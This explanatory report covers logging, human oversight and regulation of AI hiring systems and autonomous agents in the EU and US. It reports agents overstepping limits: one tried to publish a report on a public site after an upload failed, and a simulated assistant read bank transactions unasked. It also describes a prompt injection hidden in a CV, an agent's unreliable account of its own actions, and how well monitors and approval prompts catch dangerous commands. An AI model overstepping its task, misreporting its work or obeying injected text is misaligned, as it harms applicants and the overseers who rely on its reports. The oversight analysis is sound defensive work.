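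Software can record authority, checkpoints and ownership automatically. The employer can calculate the system's observed role each month as a statistic from many records. Repair and grounding are harder to record because somebody has to interpret what the recruiter was doing, and automated guesses would fill the log with doubtful entries. An employer could reasonably start with the first three elements and the monthly statistic.

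A more detailed record also exposes the recruiter more. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends keeping one record and providing a limited view of it for each purpose. The vendor would see scores and faults, the applicant would see reasons, and the auditor would see the recruiter's actions with a code in place of the recruiter's name.

### Recording outside the model

A gateway is a separate program that every request to the ranking system and every answer from it must pass through. If the gateway writes the log, a fault in the ranking system cannot silently stop the recording, and the employer can change vendors without changing its log format.

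But the gateway is one more thing that can fail, and it records only what passes through it. If a recruiter exports the ranked list to a spreadsheet and works from that for a week, the log will show one download and no decisions. The employer therefore has to block exports or accept an incomplete log. The gateway also can't record the factors behind a score unless the vendor sends them with the score.

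A gateway can lose records too. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) cites a language-model gateway whose developers found that their first audit queue had silently lost data in live use. The queue stored records in the background, after the answer had gone out.

### Keeping the keys away from the system's operators

The employer's IT department runs the ranking system, so it should not also hold the key that signs the log. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* makes the same recommendation for AI agents, though it goes too far in suggesting that any log built this way will fulfill the purpose of Article 12. In the Dublin office, the information-security team could run a small signing service under its own accounts and send the latest hash to an outside auditor every day.

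The auditor must get the matching public key directly from that team. Otherwise, an administrator could rewrite the log, sign it with a new key and supply the new public key. Two departments that report to the same director may also work together to change a record, so the daily outside copy matters more than keeping the departments separate.

Separation takes staff time and adds another possible cause of an outage, because the log stops if the signing service does. A company with one IT administrator can't divide the work, so it would do better to pay an outside firm to hold the key.

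### When the record cannot be stored

If the log's database fails, the system can either stop acting until the database recovers (failing closed) or continue without a record (failing open). Two papers from 2026 measure the overhead of waiting for the record to be written.

Shaw tested Oathpost, a program that decides whether an AI agent may take an action, such as sending an email. Oathpost stores each decision in a hash chain before returning it. If it cannot store the decision, it returns an error. The requesting program then either blocks the action or lets it proceed and writes a "gap marker", a note that the action ran without a decision. The Dublin outbox could request permission this way before sending each rejection.

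Shaw tested the system with 13 kinds of fault by crashing, freezing, slowing and disconnecting parts of it and filling its storage. Over 70 runs, including five without a fault, clients sent 155,946 requests and received 125,112 decisions. The log contained each of those decisions exactly once. In a comparison test, the database confirmed each record before writing it to disk. Crashes then destroyed the records of seven decisions that clients had already received, and the hash chains still passed their checks because the missing entries were at the end.

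The log contained 287 decisions for requests that never got an answer, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the client's two-second limit. An entry that permits a rejection therefore doesn't prove that the rejection letter was sent, so the auditor also needs the mail server's delivery record.

At 20 decisions a second, the median delay was 28 milliseconds, and storing the record took about 45% of the server's working time. One customer's log could handle a median of about 58 decisions a second with 99% of them answered within half a second. When Shaw added 50 milliseconds of delay in each direction to simulate a more distant database, clients received only about one decision a second.

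In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, Beshane (2026) measured the storage step more directly, using a prototype that returns a signed receipt showing whether the record has reached durable storage. With four parallel workers, waiting for storage raised the median delay from 0.14 milliseconds to 16 milliseconds and cut capacity from about 27,000 requests a second to about 240. With one worker, the wait was only about 4 milliseconds, because requests from parallel workers have to queue for a single log. The prototype stops completely after a failed write to avoid leaving a gap in the log.

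Each paper's tests ran on one computer, and neither paper simulated a dishonest operator. Shaw built both the system and the program that checked it. Beshane's earlier paper reported speeds that its released prototype did not reproduce, so the new paper makes a narrower set of claims tied to its code and raw results. The two papers' delays are not directly comparable because Shaw timed a whole decision and Beshane timed a single component.

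For hiring, either delay is trivial. If the employer receives 200 applications a day and each produces ten records, 2,000 waits of 28 milliseconds add up to 56 seconds a day. The main drawback of failing closed is that work stops during an outage, so the employer should decide separately for each step whether to fail closed. Scoring and rejections can wait a day for the log to recover. The portal should keep accepting applications and write gap markers, because an applicant who cannot submit before the deadline loses the chance at the job through no fault of their own.

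The employer also has to check the settings, because Oathpost fails open by default. Shaw's guarantee for enforced rules holds only if the customer switches Oathpost to fail closed.

### Override, reverse and stop

*ComplianceAtlas* checks separately whether a person can disregard, override and reverse an output, and whether each function works in the time available. The review screen handles the first two. The two-day outbox makes most reversals easy, because a recruiter can withdraw a letter before it is sent. After that, the recruiter has to reopen the application, write to the applicant and find an interview slot. However, the outbox also makes unsuccessful applicants wait two days longer for an answer.

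A stop button needs more planning. Suppose a recruiter notices that applicants with foreign degrees are all scoring below 40 and presses it when 120 of the day's 200 applications have scores. In a safe state:

- the system scores nothing further, and the outbox sends no rejections;
- the portal still accepts applications;
- the 120 scores disappear from the review screen but stay in the log;
- recruiters see all the applications in order of arrival.

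Any recruiter should be able to stop the system, but restarting it should require a second person who has looked at the cause. The stop button must also work when the log is down. Oathpost keeps its stop switches in the same database as its log, so if that database fails, an action set to fail open would go ahead without a check of the switch.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, gives the example of air traffic control, where staff can switch to a backup system during a serious incident. In the Dublin office, the backup is people reading applications in order of arrival. If the employer has too few people to do this, its recruiters will be reluctant to press the button.

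### Twenty hours of reading a day

If the employer receives 200 applications a day and properly reviewing each one takes six minutes, the reviews take 20 hours a day. A recruiter who also has meetings and interviews might have six hours a day for reading.

| Recruiters | Minutes available for each application | Read in full at six minutes each | Left unread each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 60 | 140 |
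| 2 | 3.6 | 120 | 80 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 180 | 20 |
| 4 | 7.2 | 200 | 0 |

A single recruiter who skims every application has less than two minutes for each, probably too little to notice a job missing from a blurred page. Reading 60 properly instead leaves 700 unread by the end of a five-day week. If those 60 are the highest-ranked, the employer may be making automated decisions under the SCHUFA ruling without intending to.

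Four recruiters are just enough. If ten rejected applicants a day ask for a second review and each review takes twenty minutes, that adds three hours and twenty minutes. The total is then 23 hours and 20 minutes of the 24 hours available, so a single absence would leave too little time. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* treats an absent reviewer as a failure that designers should plan for, with measures such as a time limit, a substitute or a safe fallback. If an application waits too long, a hiring system should send it to another recruiter and never reject it because time ran out.

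The daily limit in the review queue makes the shortage of review time visible, although it doesn't add hours. A manager who sees 140 applications waiting on Monday evening can add staff, extend the timetable or close the vacancy earlier. Without the limit, the recruiter would probably clear the queue by confirming rejections without properly reviewing them, and the log would still record 200 completed reviews.

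### What the contract should settle

The vendor and the employer can agree by contract who supplies what, how quickly, and at whose expense, but they cannot change which of them is legally responsible to regulators for each duty.

| Task | Vendor | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Describes the system's limits and how to review a score | Trains recruiters and gives them enough time |
| Logs | Exports scores, factors and versions in an agreed format | Records what recruiters saw and did |
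| Updates | Gives notice, and keeps old versions for re-checking | Tests the new version before using it |
| Explanations | Supplies the factors behind a score within a few days | Writes to the applicant |
| Faults | Investigates and corrects them | Reports them and stops using the system if necessary |

Colorado requires some of this. A vendor must give the employer instructions and tell it about material changes, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*. Many vendors build their products on another company's language model. Under the Colorado Department of Law's August draft, these vendors also had to make reasonable efforts to obtain that company's documentation and pass it on, if the act covered the model too.

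*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that many companies cannot show how they use each high-risk system because they assumed the vendor's documents covered it. An employer's vendor can prove how it tested version 4.1, but it does not know whether R-07 opened application 2217.

Colorado also limits how the two companies can divide the risk. The new act voids contract clauses that indemnify a party for its own discriminatory use of the technology, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). A vendor whose model marks down women could not use such a clause to make the employer pay. The two may still disagree about which of them was responsible for the discrimination, for example if the employer had configured the system to penalise career breaks. A log of every change to the settings, and who made it, would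 help resolve this.

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, an employer also takes on the provider's duties, even if it doesn't intend to, when it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it. An employer planning to retrain the ranking system on its own past hiring decisions should get legal advice first.

### One design, two offices

The two offices can share the gateway, the format of the records, the signing service, the review screen and the stop button. They can also share training and tests with planted errors. Some of the settings have to differ:

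| Setting | Dublin | Denver |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of a rejection | On request | Within 30 days, without a request |
| Second human review | Required only in some cases of fully automated decisions | On request, where commercially reasonable |
| Retention | At least six months for automatic logs, then only as long as a purpose such as a possible claim justifies | At least five years for hiring records |
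| Deletion on request | Yes, unless the employer has a legal ground to keep the data | No right for job applicants under the state's privacy law |
| AI assistance for the second reviewer | Allowed | Restricted |

A multinational can apply the stricter rule on explanations everywhere, since nothing prevents the Dublin office from sending them without a request. Retention periods have to differ, because keeping logs for five years in Dublin would probably breach the GDPR and keeping them for only fourteen months in Denver would breach Colorado's rules. This is another reason, besides US court orders, to give each office its own log and keys, even if the same software writes both logs.

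## What changes when the AI system is an agent that acts on its own?

An AI agent can take hundreds of actions before a person looks at any of them, so approving each one easily becomes a formality. Its records are also harder to use, because one task can leave unlinked entries with several agents and companies. The main EU and US rules apply to agents much as they do to other software, and very few deal with agents specifically.

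An agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools to do things such as search a database or send an email. Suppose the Dublin employer replaces its ranking system with a hiring agent. The agent reads each application, has another company's agent check the applicant's degree, updates the employer's records, and then sends a rejection or books an interview.

### Why agents are harder to oversee

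If 200 applications arrive in a day and the agent takes twelve actions on each, it takes 2,400 actions. A recruiter who spent five seconds approving each action would need three hours and twenty minutes, not including time to read the applications.

Most of those actions are easy to undo, but some are not. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, examined 998,481 tool calls (individual uses of a tool by an agent). Only 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. The figure is approximate because Anthropic's own model classified the calls and could not always tell real use from tests. The share would probably be higher in hiring, where nearly every application ends with a message to the applicant.

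Harmless steps can also add up to a harmful result. The hiring agent might have permission to export a list of applicants and permission to email the company that checks degrees. By doing both, it could send everyone's personal data to a company that needed only one person's. A recruiter who sees only the request to send an email couldn't notice this. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval screen that links each request to the agent's earlier steps and shows their combined consequences. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists limiting combined effects among the main unsolved problems in controlling agents.

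*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that an agent can stay within its permissions and still go beyond its task. Agents are also designed to look for another way to proceed when something blocks them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal incident in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check blocked the attempt.

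### Four ways to control an agent

| Scheme | What this could mean in Dublin |
|---|---|
| Approve every action | The recruiter confirms all 2,400 actions |
| Approve actions above a risk threshold | The agent reads and checks applications by itself but needs approval to send a letter |
| Set limits in advance | The agent cannot send a rejection or export applicants' data, whatever anyone tells it |
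| Review afterwards | The recruiter checks a sample of the day's actions the next morning |

Reviewing actions afterwards, which the draft EU standard calls retrospective review, lets the agent work at full speed and the reviewer see how its actions combined. It suits a change to a database entry that staff can restore, but not a letter the applicant has already read. An employer can combine the schemes, and the evidence suggests it should not rely much on approving every action.

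### What people do with approval prompts

The best data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. Until August 2026, it normally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the requests were probably safe, so the approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them before it started work, so they seem to have considered whole plans more carefully than single steps.

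Anthropic then tested whether people would notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding exercise and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

Part of the problem is that some approval prompts tell users too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 cases. Users had let the agent act without prompts in 80 of them, and 31 involved prompts with too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever that script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most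 prompts in live products show the raw command on a single line.

Many people eventually switch the prompts off. In a small study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they chose "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and only three read them carefully. Anthropic's February figures show a similar pattern over time:

| Behaviour in Claude Code | New users | Experienced users |
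|---|---|---|
| Let the agent run with full automatic approval | About 20% of sessions | Over 40% of sessions |
| Interrupt the agent while it works | 5% of turns | About 9% of turns |

A turn is the work an agent does between the user's instruction and its next stop. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving actions to monitoring the agent, and argues that lawmakers should not require people to approve every action. Anthropic sells the agent, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the experiment with dangerous commands supports it.

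The evidence that monitoring works is weaker. Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. This steering is useful, but the figures don't measure how many harmful actions users stopped or missed. Developers can also test code before they release it, while a recruiter has no similar way to test a rejection.

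Anthropic also found less human involvement in harder work, where a legislator would presumably want more. People appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones.

### Automated checks and advance limits

Claude Code's new default uses a second AI system to check each action. Actions it judges safe go ahead. If it blocks an action, the agent has to find another way or ask the user. In Anthropic's experiment, this check blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught six that the check missed. The other 110, about one in ten, would have got past both.

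Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had none of their own projects at risk. The commands tested were also plainly dangerous. A well-designed check can flag a command that deletes a company's database, but an instruction to reject application 2217 looks the same whether the rejection is right or wrong. In hiring, an automated check could stop the agent from leaking data, but it could not replace a person who reads the application. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

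A threshold also leaves the hardest decisions to a person. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 attempted actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions.

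| Scheme | Unrequested actions blocked | Average number of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The user approves every action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| A model reviews each action and refers some to the user | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| The user sets rules in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 |

The reviewing model correctly referred all seven unrequested actions to users, who then approved them 46% of the time. The threshold cut the number of prompts by almost half, but it did not make users much better at answering the rest.

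Advance rules did worst, mainly because people put off deciding. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. The few "never" rules blocked all 31 actions they covered.

The simulation put nobody's money or data at risk, and participants may have welcomed some actions they hadn't requested, since nearly everyone allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight. Yan also added people to the group with advance rules after random assignment had ended. Even so, the results suggest that an employer should set a few absolute limits and build them into the software instead of asking each recruiter to choose. In Dublin, the obvious limits would be on sending rejections and exporting applicants' data.

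### Logs that do not join up

The hiring agent's log might show that it requested a degree check and received the answer "no degree found". The other company's log would show a search of a university register. If the two entries share no reference number, an investigator has to match them by time, which is unreliable when both agents handle hundreds of cases an hour.

Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, calls this evidence fragmentation and identifies two related problems. The decision is spread over many small steps, so no single log entry contains it, and responsibility becomes unclear when one agent passes work to another. Solozobov compared four kinds of system against a six-part decision record covering context, logic, boundaries, quality, timing and any human override. Systems that follow fixed rules could completely fill in five of the six parts,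 while systems of agents could completely fill in none. The comparison analyzed designs using Solozobov's own scheme and did not test working systems, so a well-built agent might do better.

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a working system in which agents checked applicants for a US consumer credit product. One agent coordinated others that verified identity documents, retrieved credit-bureau data and looked up the lender's policies. None of the agent frameworks, the ready-made software developers use to build agents, produced logs that could by themselves support the reasons Regulation B requires a lender to give when it refuses credit.

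Engineers could use the logs to find faults. But the entries for tool calls did not include the applicant's case number, so an auditor who started from a refusal could not reliably find the documents and checks behind it. The team changed every tool so that each call included the case number. Internal auditors could then reconstruct the full chain of calls from that number alone.

Internal audit also found that the agents had been applying an outdated policy and putting customers through unnecessary checks. Security testing had found neither this nor the missing case numbers. Afterwards, each log entry recorded the policy version the agent had used, and a person had to approve a new version before the agents could apply it.

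The agents settled about four in five cases on the same day, compared with a median of two to three days under the old process. The rest went to human reviewers and could take up to a week, so some applicants may have waited longer than before. This evidence comes from one deployment and from the people who worked on it, but they had little reason to invent the gap in their own logs.

### What it takes to show who authorised what

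A case number connects the entries but does not show that anyone had the authority to take the action. *Authorization Architectures* traces authority from a person to the organisation that runs the agent, then to a coordinating agent, any sub-agents and finally the tools. Each should pass on no more authority than it received. A login record can't establish this, because an agent may use a valid account to do something its user never delegated.

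For application 2217, an investigator would need at least the following:

| Information | Entry |
|---|---|
| Shared task identifier | Task 5530, in both companies' logs |
| Delegating person, and the limits they set | R-07; the agent may check degrees and book interviews but not reject anyone |
| Identity of each agent | The employer's hiring agent 2.3, which passed the check to the other company's agent 1.8 |
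| Action requested | Look up a degree from 2014 |
| Action carried out | Agent 1.8 searched the register for 2041 and found nothing |

The mistake is visible only when someone compares the last two rows, because the employer's own log contains a correct request and a plausible answer. The employer's contract should therefore require the checking company to record the task identifier and hand over its log entries on request.

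Guda and colleagues' design also writes one entry before a tool runs and another when it finishes. If the system crashes in between, the unmatched first entry reveals it. When the evidence for a case is incomplete, the design sends the case to a person instead of refusing it automatically. Their proof that this works assumes that every tool call goes through the shared checkpoint.

### Why the agent's own account is not enough

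The hiring agent's own explanation of why it turned down applicant 2217 would be poor evidence, though quicker to get. The Replit agent's account of the backups was poor evidence too. The hiring agent would give the lack of a degree as the reason, because that is the information it received from the other company's agent.

Someone may also have manipulated the agent. In an attack called prompt injection, an applicant could hide an instruction in a CV telling the agent to book an interview and give "strong relevant experience" as the reason. The agent's explanation would then repeat the applicant's words. A record made outside the agent would preserve the CV and the booking, so an investigator could find the hidden text.

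Anthropic applies similar reasoning to the automated check described in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The check receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's own messages, so the agent cannot influence the result with a persuasive justification.

An outside record shows what the agent received and did, but not why. The agent's explanation can still give an investigator useful leads. A lender that must state its actual reasons would be safer using agents to collect the facts and a scoring system with measurable factors to make the decision. Guda and colleagues suggest that auditors compare the recorded reasons with the policy that applied at the time. They acknowledge that this would miss a manipulated decision that fit the policy.

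### A proposed format for agents' logs

Companies could join their logs more easily if every agent used the same format. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes one. It is a draft submitted in March to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Any individual can submit such a draft, and this one has no official standing. The March version was due to expire on 29 September 2026.

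Every record would contain eleven fields, including the agent's identity and version, a session number, the type of action, its outcome and the hash of the previous record. When an agent delegates work, the record would identify the agent that receives it. An optional field for human overrides would hold the reason for the override and the action the agent would otherwise have taken. This field is a good idea because an ordinary log may show nothing when a person blocks an action.

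None of the proposal's eleven fields identifies the person who started the task, and the session number alone does not link the work of two companies' agents. The agent produces the records and can sign them with its own key, so a hijacked agent could sign false ones. An optional hash of the agent's reasoning would not make that reasoning accurate. An employer could avoid some of these problems by having a gateway outside the agent write records in the same format.

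Sharif's description of the law is also unreliable. The draft gives August 2026 as the start date for the AI Act's logging duty, but the EU has since postponed it. The draft also states that Article 12(2) requires logging to follow recognised standards, though the article contains no such requirement.

### The rules that apply to agents

The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents. It classifies a system by its intended purpose, so an agent sold for hiring is high-risk, while a general office assistant usually is not. An employer that uses the office assistant to rank applicants changes its purpose, which could make it high-risk, and the employer would then take on the provider's duties under Article 25. Oversight must match a system's autonomy, so an agent that sends letters should need stronger controls than software that only produces a ranking.

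US bank regulators have left agents out of their main guidance on models. The Federal Reserve issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) on 17 April 2026, jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It describes how banks, mostly those with more than $30 billion in assets, should test, monitor and document their models. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", but the regulators still expect banks to decide on suitable governance and controls for them.

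A large Denver bank that scores loan applicants with a conventional machine-learning model has detailed guidance on checking that model, but much less guidance if it gives the same work to an agent that can also contact applicants. The guidance is not enforceable for any model, which makes the difference smaller in practice. Regulators can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law, and Regulation B applies whichever technology the bank uses. In April, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced plans for a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". Such a request collects comments and does not create duties.

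The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerages, has been more specific. It first discussed the risks of agents in its annual report of December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The chapter on the subject, FINRA's *GenAI*, suggested that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access, where to involve a person, how to track the agent's actions and how to restrict them. FINRA wrote only that considerations "may include" such restrictions, although Guda and colleagues call them mandatory. FINRA's *Agentic AI Graphic* (2026) includes a disclaimer that its observations create no new requirements and that existing rules still apply.

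FINRA's newest report, published on 7 December 2026, goes further. It suggests narrow access to systems, detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026). The last practice is a limit set in advance, the kind that worked best in Yan's experiment. It would also rule out trade-execution agents, which FINRA listed in January among the types firms were exploring. A quarter of FINRA's member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

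In February 2026, NIST also published a concept paper on how organisations could identify AI agents, limit their authority and trace their actions, and asked for comments. The paper proposes a demonstration project and imposes no duties. In high-impact federal systems, the existing control AU-10, on proving who did what, already seems to cover agents.
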